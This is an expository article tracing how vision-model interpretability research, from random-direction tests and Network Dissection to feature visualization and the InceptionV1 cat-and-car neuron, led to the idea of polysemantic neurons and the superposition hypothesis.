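# How the Circuits research on vision models arrived at the superposition hypothesis, 2020 to 2021

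## Neurons, directions and features in an image classifier

The superposition hypothesis is that an artificial neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has neurons, by spreading properties over several neurons in overlapping patterns. Six researchers at OpenAI proposed it in March 2020 in the online journal Distill. They had been studying an image classifier neuron by neuron, and some neurons were hard to interpret on their own, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Their argument depends on the terms neuron, direction and feature, which have narrower meanings here than in ordinary speech.

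### The network

The classifier was InceptionV1, which *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced as GoogLeNet. Both names are still in use. The network takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a probability for each of 1,000 categories. Its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, came from training on about 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. Seven versions of the network, with their answers averaged, won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest. The correct category was missing from their combined five best guesses for 6.67% of the images.

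The categories are fine-grained, and about a hundred of them are kinds of dog. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In*, the essay that introduced superposition, that the network therefore uses many neurons to detect dogs.

An image passes through three ordinary layers and then nine larger "mixed" layers. Each layer computes its values on a grid of positions laid over the image, and the grid gets coarser as the layers get wider:

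| Layers | Grid of positions | Neurons in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| conv2d1, conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 64, 192 |
| mixed3a, mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 256, 480 |
| mixed4a to mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 512, 512, 512, 528, 832 |
| mixed5a, mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 832, 1,024 |

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, compared an early, a middle and a late layer. They found mostly textures and simple patterns in the early layer, mixed3b. In the middle layer, mixed4c, they found things that many categories share, such as eyes, leaves and water. In the late layer, mixed5b, they found things close to the final categories.

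A network of this kind runs the same detectors at every position in the image, so a layer's output is a block of numbers with two axes for position and a third for the detector, or channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes this block as a cube. In the Circuits work, a "neuron", or unit, is a whole channel, which is one detector with one set of weights, wherever in the image it responds. The label 4e:55 means unit 55 of layer mixed4e, which is the cat-and-car neuron. For a single photograph, this neuron produces 14 × 14 = 196 activations, one for each position. Some earlier writing used "neuron" only for the detector at a single position.

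Distill's page for the project describes InceptionV1 as having "around 10,000 unique neurons", which is a loose count. The layers in the table add up to 5,808, or 7,280 with the small intermediate layers described below. Either way, there are few enough for a handful of people to look at every neuron, as the researchers planned to do.

### One step of computation

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of activations from the layer before, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

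y = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a neuron has no bias, excitatory (positive) weights of 0.5 and 0.4 on two inputs, and an inhibitory (negative) weight of −1 on a third. If the inputs fire at 3, 2 and 1, the weighted sum is 1.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.3, and the neuron fires at that value. If the third input rises to 4, the sum falls to −1.7 and the neuron does not fire.

A 5 × 5 convolution has 25 weights for every pair of input and output neurons, one for each relative position, so the weights show where the input excites the output and where it inhibits it. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with curve detectors in mixed3b, which respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. The weights from an earlier, cruder curve detector of the same orientation are positive along an arc and slightly negative or zero around it. The weights from an earlier detector of the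 opposite orientation are negative along the arc. The later neuron therefore responds when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one.

The mixed layers complicate this because each has four parallel branches that concatenate their outputs. In mixed4e, which receives 528 channels, one branch is a 1 × 1 convolution (a weighted sum across channels at a single position) with 256 neurons. Two others use 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 convolutions and have 320 and 128 neurons. The last takes the largest value in each small neighbourhood, then applies a 1 × 1 convolution with 128 neurons. Large convolutions over many channels take a lot of computation, so Szegedy and colleagues put a 1 × 1 "bottleneck" in front of them. In the 5 × 5 branch, the bottleneck reduces the 528 channels to 32, which cuts the number of weights from about 1.7 million (528 × 128 × 25) to about 119,000.

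The bottleneck makes the weights harder to interpret. No single weight connects a neuron in mixed4d to a neuron in the 5 × 5 branch of mixed4e, because every path runs through the 32 channels in between. The Circuits researchers multiply the two sets of weights together and treat the product as one connection, which ignores the ReLU in the bottleneck. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) calls such products "expanded weights" and shows how they can mislead. The neuron 3b:345 detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. A fine-texture detector two layers back may influence it strongly, exciting it by one route and inhibiting it by another. These effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the connection seems to vanish. Many of the weights in the Circuits articles are such products, so they are good approximations at best.

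### Activation space, directions and features

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, define activation space as the set of all possible combinations of neuron activations. For the layer mixed4e, this space has 832 dimensions, one axis per neuron, and each position in a photograph gives one point in it. A direction in this space is a linear combination of neurons, such as "this neuron plus half of that one". A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis.

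Suppose neuron A fires only for curves and neuron B only for fur, and their activations are written as a pair (A, B). An image patch with a strong curve gives (3, 0), a furry patch gives (0, 2), and a patch with both gives (3, 2). The direction for "curve" is (1, 0), the axis of A, so A's activation alone is enough to detect a curve.

Suppose instead that a green patch makes both neurons fire, giving (2, 2). The direction for "green" is then (1, 1), halfway between the axes. Neither neuron alone identifies green, because another patch might produce (2, 0), but the sum of the two activations is 4 for the green patch and 2 for the other. A neuron in the next layer can separate the two patches with two weights of 1 and a bias of −2. It outputs ReLU(2 + 2 − 2) = 2 for the green patch and ReLU(2 + 0 − 2) = 0 for the other. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses a code of this sort,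 taken from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, in which green is the sum of two neurons and square is the sum of two others.

Most of the arithmetic a network performs is weighted sums, and a weighted sum can pick out a direction between the axes just as it can pick out an axis. A later layer can therefore use whatever lies along a direction without any special mechanism. This is one reason why Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, regard directions as the natural way for such networks to represent information.

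"Feature" is the least settled of these terms. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines it as a scalar function of the input, a rule that assigns one number to each image, and adds that the features of a neural network are directions. This definition is so broad that it makes "features correspond to directions" almost automatically true. The claim has empirical content when it is about "meaningful features", which respond to some property of the input that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

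Olah later criticized the wide definition in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) because it makes any mixture of features a feature too, so "car or cat" would qualify just as "car" does. He is also uneasy about requiring a property that people can articulate, because a network might use properties that people have no words for. Elhage and colleagues tentatively defined a feature as something to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, still describes the feature as "a central yet elusive concept". The definition matters for superposition because determining whether a layer holds more features than neurons requires some view of what counts as a feature.

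### The Circuits thread and its three claims

*Zoom In*, by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, all at OpenAI, appeared on March 10, 2020. Olah wrote most of the text. He had begun trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, and Goh and then Cammarata extended the work. Cammarata traced much larger circuits, and Schubert analysed a family of neurons that respond where fine texture meets coarse texture.

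Distill published machine learning articles with interactive figures. Olah and Carter were its founding editors, according to *Distill*, Y Combinator's launch announcement. The essay opened a "thread", an experimental collection of short articles and critical comments on one narrow topic, with an open Slack channel for discussion. Anyone could suggest an article. Contributors of earlier articles in the thread decided whether to include it, and an uninvolved editor intervened if they disagreed. Distill asked readers to treat the contents as early-stage exploratory research. Eight more articles appeared in the thread before the journal went on hiatus in 2021.

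The essay makes three claims:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, they correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
- Analogous features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

In this research, a circuit is a subgraph of the network, consisting of a set of features and the weights between them. OpenAI gives a small example in presenting a website for browsing neurons. The network builds a car detector (neuron 4c:447) from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237).

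"Zoom In" called all three claims speculative. It modelled them on three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology and one of which turned out to be badly wrong. The paper described its evidence for universality as anecdotal. Curve detectors and a few other simple features had recurred in several networks, but the paper made no systematic comparison. It suggested that circuits research could survive the failure of universality, but not the failure of the other two claims.

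The researchers had more evidence that features are meaningful. Their case for curve detectors combined several kinds of test. Images optimized to excite these neurons contained curves, and so did the ImageNet photographs that excited them most. The neurons responded to artificial curves only near the expected orientation, and they did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. The researchers also set the weights by hand, following their own account of the circuit, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. They conceded that none of this rules out a rare second kind of stimulus that also excites the neurons.

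### Why start with neurons?

The claims about circuits and universality depend on the claim about features, because circuits are connections between features and universality is a comparison of features. Olah's 2022 essay explains this dependence through an analogy with reverse engineering a computer program. A reader cannot interpret the instruction y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. In a neural network, weights correspond to instructions and activations to variables, so a reader cannot interpret a weight of 0.8 between two neurons without knowing what both neurons represent.

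Tabulating the network's output for every possible image, without studying its variables, is also impractical. An input to InceptionV1 consists of 224 × 224 × 3, or 150,528, numbers, so there are far too many possible images to go through. The best hope of understanding the network is to break its activations into parts that a person can understand one at a time.

Neurons were the obvious parts to try because ReLU gives their axes a special status. In a purely linear network, one could rotate the activation space, apply the reverse rotation to the next layer's weights, and have the same network with different neurons. ReLU prevents this because it acts on each axis separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the original pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Elhage and colleagues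 call axes with this special status a privileged basis. Olah compares the effect to a processor whose operations act on whole bytes, which encourages programs to keep related information in the same byte.

This makes features more likely to align with single neurons, but does not guarantee it. How often they do is an empirical question, and InceptionV1 was a favourable network in which to study it. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues had chosen it for their 2018 article because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not know why. A high share of interpretable neurons in InceptionV1 is therefore weak evidence about other networks. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons corresponding to one clean feature seem to be rare in large language models.

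## 2013 to 2017: single neurons are questioned and the cat-and-car neuron is found

Before the cat-and-car neuron was found in 2017, researchers had disagreed for several years about whether single neurons were worth interpreting. They usually interpreted a neuron by collecting the images that excite it most strongly and looking for something the images have in common. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this method works any better for single neurons than for arbitrary mixtures of neurons.

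### Neurons and random directions

Let φ(x) be the list of activations that an image x produces in a layer. The images that most activate neuron i are those with the largest φ(x) · eᵢ, where eᵢ is the direction along that neuron's axis. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random direction v, which represents a randomly weighted combination of the layer's neurons, and collected the images with the largest φ(x) · v. They did this for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. None of the images had been used to train the networks.

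"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) compared single neurons with random directions in activation space. On MNIST, the digits that most activated one neuron were 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round stroke at the bottom. The digits that scored highest along one random direction were all 2s with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top images also looked coherent for both neurons and random directions. The paper concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole and that the neurons' axes are no better than random ones for inspecting it.

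They judged this by eye from a few rows of images for each condition, so they could have missed a moderate difference between neurons and random directions. Their descriptions were also loose. They described one MNIST neuron as "sensitive to upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", which is easier to satisfy because an image needs only one of the two strokes.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) viewed single neurons more favorably in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. They built a tool that displays every activation in a near copy of AlexNet while a person moves objects in front of a webcam. In the fourth and fifth layers they found neurons for text, flowers, fruit and faces, representations they called "surprisingly local". They also found that neuron 2 of the fifth layer, conv5, responded most strongly to dog faces but also fired for flowers on a blanket.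 None of its nine top training images contained flowers, so anyone who looked only at those images would have taken it for a dog-face detector.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a count. They assembled a dataset called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. The test of a neuron then runs as follows:

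1. Record the neuron's activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold that it exceeds only 0.5% of the time.
2. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the image, and mark the regions above the threshold.
3. For each concept, take the area that is both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide it by the area that is either marked or labelled. Both areas are totals over the whole dataset. The ratio is the "intersection over union", or IoU.
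4. Count the neuron as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts it has a detector for. The cut-off of 0.04 is permissive. If the marked regions and the labelled regions each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, because 8 / 192 is about 0.042. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the counts but left the ranking of networks stable.

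They applied the test to the 256 neurons of conv5 in an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. Then they rotated the activation space at random, so that each new axis was a random mixture of the old ones, and repeated the test. The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotation destroys no information, because it can be reversed. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) confirmed that a network can use the rotated layer. After they retrained the later layers on it, accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% with the original axes. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on another collection of scenes and on ImageNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

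### How both results can be right

Szegedy and colleagues examined the few images with the highest activations, whereas the IoU is computed from the top 0.5% of activations over a whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues found that the two methods can disagree. The top images for one random mixture all seemed to show heads, but its IoU was lower than that of the best single head neuron.

For example, suppose again that neuron A fires only for curves and neuron B only for fur, and take the direction (1, 1), which adds the two activations. A patch of curved fur with activations (3, 3) scores 6, while a bare curve (3, 0) and a patch of straight fur (0, 3) each score 3. The top images are therefore all curved fur, which looks like a single feature. Bare curves and straight fur both appear further down the ranking, which shows that the direction mixes two features.

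Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran a more careful version of the 2013 comparison on BERT, a language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. There were only 25 to 33 sets of each kind.

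The patterns also depended on the dataset. Neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs in one dataset and historical events in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the furthest points in any direction tend to come from one neighbourhood. Their result is good evidence that top examples make a direction look more coherent than it is. It is weaker evidence about whether neurons are special in vision models, because the BERT layer they studied does not end in a ReLU, and the ReLU is the main reason to expect special axes in InceptionV1.

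*Network Dissection* has blind spots of its own. A direction that matches something outside Broden's vocabulary scores nothing. The headline figure counts distinct concepts, so it is not the fall in the share of directions that a person could interpret. And because each neuron gets only its best label, a neuron with two unrelated meanings can pass as a detector for one of them. Bau and colleagues did notice neurons of this sort in a GoogLeNet trained on scenes. In its layer 4e, unit 225 responded to horses and dogs, and unit 759 to white ellipsoids and jets. They described these as generalizations of a concept. (This was not the ImageNet version of the network, so the unit numbers do not carry over.)

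A side experiment in Network Dissection bears on whether a shortage of neurons forces concepts to share them. The researchers removed AlexNet's final, fully connected layers and tripled the width of conv5 from 256 to 768 neurons. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the layer had detectors for many more concepts. This is consistent with a shortage, although a wider layer also has more neurons that could match a label. Widening it further, to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, added no significant number of concepts. The paper leaves open whether AlexNet had reached the limit of its ability to separate concepts or had run out of concepts that helped with the task.

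Random directions are a poor test of whether networks store features between the axes, because most directions could be meaningless while a few well-chosen ones are easier to interpret than any neuron. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for such directions in an early layer of another image classifier, ResNet50, by clustering the activations of its 256 neurons. They scored each direction by the similarity of the five images that activated it most, using an automatic measure that agreed moderately well with human judgements. The cluster directions scored higher than the neurons. A score based on the top five images has the same weakness as the 2013 comparison, but the cluster directions still did better than the neurons in a further test with images that activated them less strongly.

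### Neurons with several facets

A neuron can also respond to images that look nothing alike and still represent one concept. For example, an output neuron for "grocery store" has to fire both for rows of fruit and for a shopfront seen from the car park. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) calls each of these kinds of image a facet, and a neuron that has several facets multifaceted.

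Researchers had been making synthetic images for neurons by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. This procedure does not determine which facet the image should show, so different parts of the image could end up showing different facets. An image for "bell pepper" might contain bits of red and green peppers at several sizes. Donglai Wei and colleagues had already separated some styles within a class, such as two kinds of "pool table" picture, in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (2015), but they showed only two per class.

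Nguyen and colleagues started the optimization from an average of similar training images instead of from noise. For an output neuron, they took the roughly 1,300 training images of its class and described each one by its 4,096 activations in a late layer. They reduced these to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, then to two with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar items close together, and divided the resulting points into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest its centre to get a blurry starting picture with the right general colours and layout.

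The resulting images separated red, yellow and green peppers from one another, and the inside of a cinema from its façade at night. The "bow tie" neuron had facets for a tie on a white background, for people wearing one and for cats wearing one. These facets are varied but recognizably related.

Neurons inside the network have no class to draw images from, so the authors used the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated each neuron most. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed first in rotation and colour, then, in later layers, in the number of objects and finally in the kind of object. In the two fully connected layers before the output, where each neuron has a single activation for the whole image, the authors found neurons that looked like "an amalgam of very different, high level concepts". One of these neurons had turtles,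 scuba divers, sharks and whales among its top 15 images, which suggests it detects underwater things, but its top 1,000 also included bells, human faces and trucks.

It remained unclear whether such neurons really mix concepts. The optimization for the underwater neuron produced something like a turtle with goggles even when it started from faces or cars. The neuron might therefore respond to a single shape, a rounded outline like a pair of goggles, that happens to occur in all these images. The authors applied two methods that highlight the pixels responsible for an activation. Deconvolution gave results too noisy to interpret. Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the outlines of divers and turtles, but also of a bell, heads and car wheels, as expected under either explanation.

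A set of 1,000 images is also very broad. The 50,000 images contain about 50 per class, so even a perfect ostrich neuron would have about 950 images of other things in its top 1,000. The lizards and leopards in the actual ostrich neuron's set are therefore little reason on their own to call it a mixture. Even so, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites this paper's supplement, alongside Olah's work, when it introduces neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

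### Feature visualization

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in Distill on November 7, 2017. Their method refines an idea that Dumitru Erhan proposed in 2009, which Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, write as a search for the image x\* that maximizes a neuron's activation h(x) among images of a fixed overall magnitude ρ:

x\* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

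The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The program starts from an image of random noise and calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats.

The first choice is the objective, the quantity to maximize. It can be the activation at a single position, layerₙ[x, y, z], or the activation of a whole channel, layerₙ[:, :, z], where n is the layer and z the channel. Most images in the article use the whole channel. One could instead search a dataset for photographs that produce a high activation, but these may share features that don't cause it, such as a background that usually accompanies an object. Optimizing an image helps to separate what activates the neuron from what only tends to appear alongside it.

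Without further constraints, the procedure produces a noisy image full of fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly. The authors suspect a close relationship with adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them, which Szegedy and colleagues had described in the same 2013 paper as the random directions. Regularization is the general name for constraints that keep the image closer to something natural. Olah and his co-authors relied mainly on two techniques:

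- At each step, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that excites the neuron only in one exact alignment does not survive this.
- The program does not adjust pixels directly. It adjusts the strengths of the waves, coarse and fine, that add up to the image (its Fourier components), after scaling them to have equal energy and removing the usual correlations between colours. This changes which adjustments count as small, and makes fine noise less likely to dominate.

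A typical image took 2,560 steps. Other researchers had used a second network, trained on photographs, to keep the image realistic. This gives the most lifelike pictures but makes it hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the second network. The 2017 images avoid this problem. However, people in later experiments found such images less helpful than real photographs for predicting what excites a neuron, so Klindt and colleagues used photographs.

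### The diversity term

Optimization usually gives one strongly positive example, so it may reveal only one facet of what a neuron responds to. Nguyen and colleagues had addressed this by starting from different images. *Feature Visualization* offers a simpler remedy, optimizing several images together and adding a term to the objective that favours differences between them.

The term comes from work on style transfer, the technique of redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting. For each image, the program computes a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels i and j fires at the same positions:

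Gᵢⱼ = Σ layerₙ[x, y, i] · layerₙ[x, y, j], summed over all positions x, y

It then writes out each matrix as one long list of numbers, vec(G), and compares the lists for every pair of images a and b by their cosine similarity. This is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. The diversity term is the negative of the total:

C = − Σ (vec(Gᵃ) · vec(Gᵇ)) / (‖vec(Gᵃ)‖ ‖vec(Gᵇ)‖), summed over all a and all b ≠ a

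For example, a layer might have two channels and two positions. In image a, only the first channel fires, with activation 1 at both positions, so vec(Gᵃ) is (2, 0, 0, 0). In image b, only the second channel fires, again with activation 1 at both positions, so vec(Gᵇ) is (0, 0, 0, 2). Their cosine similarity is 0, so C is 0, its maximum when activations are never negative. In image c, only the first channel fires, with activation 1 at one position, which gives (1, 0, 0, 0). The similarity of a and c is 1, and C is −2 because the sum counts the pair in both orders. Images therefore have to excite different combinations of channels to count as diverse, and moving a pattern elsewhere in the image or repeating it less often is not enough.

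The program maximizes the neuron's activation and the diversity term together, so the images should differ from one another while each still excites the neuron. The pressure to differ can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. The researchers therefore used the images to form a guess about the neuron and checked the guess against photographs.

### Fur, balls, and cats with cars

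Neuron 4a:143 illustrates the procedure. A single optimized image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the neuron detected the top of a dog's head. Adding the diversity term produced some images without eyes and one with edges that curved upwards, but all of them had the texture of fur. The photographs supported the broader reading that the neuron responded to fur texture. One of them showed a spoon with a colour and texture close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

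For 5a:9, in a later layer, the diversity term produced several kinds of ball. The authors would have liked to see footballs clearly separated from golf and tennis balls, but the facets plainly belonged to one idea, like the differently coloured peppers of 2016.

The images for 4e:55 showed cats, foxes and cars. The article describes the neuron as responding to both animals' faces and to car bodies, and gives it as an example of neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas". It pairs the optimized images with photographs from the dataset, but does not report how many photographs show each subject or investigate what cats and cars might have in common. The neuron illustrated a difficulty in 2017, and Olah and colleagues did not make it a leading example of what they named polysemantic neurons until 2020.

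The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows more cases like this. It has images for every channel from layer 3a to layer 5b, with brief notes on each layer. Neurons that react to multiple unrelated concepts begin to appear in 4d. In 4e the concepts are usually still visually similar. One neuron responds to satellite dishes and sombreros, both round and shallow, and another to turtle shells and fretted instruments. Such a neuron might be detecting a single shape or texture, as with the goggles. By 5b, most of the images are "nonsensical collages", and the neurons no longer seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas. The notes are impressions from browsing and include no count of the mixed neurons in each layer.

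The article concludes from examples like 4e:55 that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding neural networks. It considers directions in activation space as an alternative. Some combinations of neurons made sense. For instance, adding a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics gave a black-and-white mosaic. The authors reported that their experience was broadly consistent with both sides of the dispute between Szegedy and Bau. Random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than neurons did. They gave no rates, and they hand-picked interpretable random directions for their illustrations.

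This left them without another unit to study in place of the neuron. A layer has a limited number of neurons to examine but infinitely many directions, and hundreds of these directions may interact in a single image. They wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions" and did not know whether particularly meaningful directions existed.

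## March 2020: polysemantic neurons are named and distinguished

*Feature Visualization* had already contrasted 4e:55, the cat-and-car neuron, with neurons whose varied images form a mostly coherent idea. In March 2020 Olah and colleagues named neurons like 4e:55 polysemantic. They argued that cats and cars excite 4e:55 separately, not through something they have in common.

### Pure, multifaceted and polysemantic

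The glossary of "Zoom In" distinguishes pure from polysemantic features by the latent variables they respond to. A latent variable is a property of the scene that the pixels reveal only indirectly, such as whether it contains a dog. A pure feature responds to one latent variable, and a polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated ones. "Multifaceted", a term from Nguyen and colleagues, covers any feature that responds to several different cases. Polysemantic neurons are therefore a special case of multifaceted neurons, others of which respond to related cases, such as a dog's head seen from different sides.

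Under these definitions, a neuron can be both multifaceted and pure. A neuron that fires for left-facing and right-facing dog heads has two facets, but one variable, the presence of a dog's head, accounts for both. Its firing does not depend on the direction the dog faces, which is a separate variable.

The glossary gives no test for whether two cases are "unrelated", so someone has to judge. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, published three months later in 2020, shows why this is difficult. Its method describes a neuron by joining labelled concepts with logical operators, and scores the description by its overlap with the neuron's activations (the IoU measure from Network Dissection). For one neuron, "indoor greenhouse" scored 0.098, and "indoor greenhouse OR greenhouse OR vegetable garden" scored 0.130. The paper labels this neuron "plants", but labels another neuron, which responds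 to mountains and highways, polysemantic. Both neurons respond to more than one labelled concept, and a reader can tell the two kinds apart only by knowing that greenhouses and vegetable gardens are full of plants.

### How the dog-head neuron combines two poses

Olah and colleagues used a dog-head neuron in InceptionV1 as their example of a multifaceted neuron that is not polysemantic. They traced its circuit across four layers. Over three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. The pathways inhibit each other at every step, so evidence for a left-facing head counts against a right-facing one. Both pathways excite the final neurons, which respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

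A simplified version with made-up numbers shows the effect. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

L = ReLU(l − r), R = ReLU(r − l), head = ReLU(L + R)

A left-facing head with l = 3 and r = 1 gives L = 2 and R = 0, so the head neuron outputs 2. A right-facing head with l = 1 and r = 3 gives the same output. If the evidence is equally strong for both poses, say l = r = 3, both pathways and the head neuron output 0. The essay therefore describes the circuit as having some properties of XOR ("one or the other, but not both") as well as OR.

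The real circuit also uses position. Some of its neurons detect a head joined to a neck, and a head excites them only on the side where it should be. At the final step, the regions in which left-facing and right-facing heads excite the neuron extend from the centre in opposite directions, so the snouts of both converge on the same point.

A simpler detector could have responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced the more elaborate version. They also found that parts of a head influence the final neurons through more direct routes that bypass the left and right pathways, so the circuit is only part of the explanation. They planned to test their account by editing the weights, but the essay reports no such test.

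### The argument that 4e:55 is polysemantic

A neuron that fires for both cats and cars may be detecting a property they share, in which case it only looks polysemantic. Otherwise, it is polysemantic and detects each of them separately. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) made this distinction in an aside to its study of CLIP, a later OpenAI model trained on images paired with text. Its example of a possible shared property was that a cat's eyes may look like a car's lights.

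Both groups decided the question with feature visualization. The reasoning, with one implicit premise added, goes like this:

1. Everything in an optimized image is there because it made the neuron fire more.
2. If the neuron detected something common to cats and cars, the images would show that common property. They would not need details that only cats or only cars have. (The 2020 essay leaves this premise unstated.)
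3. The images show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars.
4. The neuron therefore responds to cats and cars as separate cases.

Goh and colleagues added that the cat's head is coherent as a whole, and concluded that the neuron was "genuinely OR(cat, car)".

The OR is approximate because a neuron outputs a quantity rather than a yes or no. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(cat + car), where each term measures how strongly the image shows a cat or a car. If a clear example of either contributes 3, the neuron outputs 3 for one alone and 6 for both together. When a later neuron receives a 3, that number alone doesn't determine which of the two was in the image.

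The dog-head neuron has the same logical form, OR(left-facing head, right-facing head), so merging two cases is not enough to make 4e:55 polysemantic. A more useful test is whether the network loses information it needs by merging them. None of ImageNet's thousand categories depends on which way a dog faces, so a classifier can discard the pose without making mistakes, but it has to distinguish a cat from a car. This test depends on the task, since a network trained to report where animals are looking would have to treat the two poses as separate variables.

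### What excites the neuron

The three Distill articles that discuss 4e:55 describe it differently:

| Article | Animals | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization*, 2017 | Two types of animal face, with cats and foxes in the images | Car bodies |
| Olah and colleagues, 2020 | Cat faces with eyes and whiskers, and furry cat legs | Shiny fronts of cars |
| Goh and colleagues, 2021 | A coherent cat head with whiskers | Chrome and corners |

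The 2020 essay refers readers to the 2017 article for a fuller discussion, but that article has just one sentence about the neuron and a captioned row of images. The later descriptions don't mention foxes, and only the 2020 essay mentions legs. The descriptions may be of much the same images or of new ones. None of the articles reports how often each kind of image excites the neuron.

The differences affect how one would interpret the neuron. If it responds to fox faces as strongly as to cat faces, its animal meaning is a type of face rather than a species. Cat legs look nothing like cat faces, but both are parts of a cat, so one could count two meanings (cat and car) or three (cat face, cat leg and car front). Either count supports calling the neuron polysemantic, since that requires only two unrelated meanings.

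A retelling on AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, adds an experiment. If the neuron detected "sleekness", other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should excite it too. According to the website, researchers have run experiments like this on similar neurons and found that they activate only for cats and cars.

None of the three Distill discussions of 4e:55 mentions sleekness, snakes or ferrets, and AISafety.info names no study. The retelling may be a loose description of feature visualization with the diversity term, since it describes generating many different images that excite the neuron and looking for snakes among them. If none of the optimized images contains a snake, that is some evidence that the neuron doesn't respond to sleekness. But it cannot show that the neuron fires "only" for cats and cars, and the 2017 images included foxes. A second stimulus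 can easily escape notice, as with Yosinski and colleagues' dog-face neuron, which also fired for flowers on a blanket.

### Could there be an unnoticed shared feature?

Some neurons in layer 4e seem to respond to a feature that different objects share. *Feature Visualization — Appendix* describes most of the mixed concepts in 4e as visually similar, as with the satellite dishes and sombreros. The goggle-like outline in the images for Nguyen and colleagues' underwater neuron was another possible shared feature. But the images for 4e:55 look like cats or like cars, and no one has pointed out a shape common to both.

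That contrast is weaker than it seems, because the 4e:55 images were optimized with the diversity term, which favours images that excite different channels and can add unrelated details. If 4e:55 really detected two round, shiny things side by side, the diversity term would favour drawing them once in fur and once in metal, and a person would see a cat's face and the front of a car.

The legs are the best evidence against this explanation, since a furry leg has no pair of round, shiny things in it. Whiskers are weaker evidence, because the network may have learned that whiskers go with cats' eyes. A vaguer shared property, such as a statistic of edges that people have no word for, is harder to rule out by looking at the images, because people describe an image by the parts they recognize.

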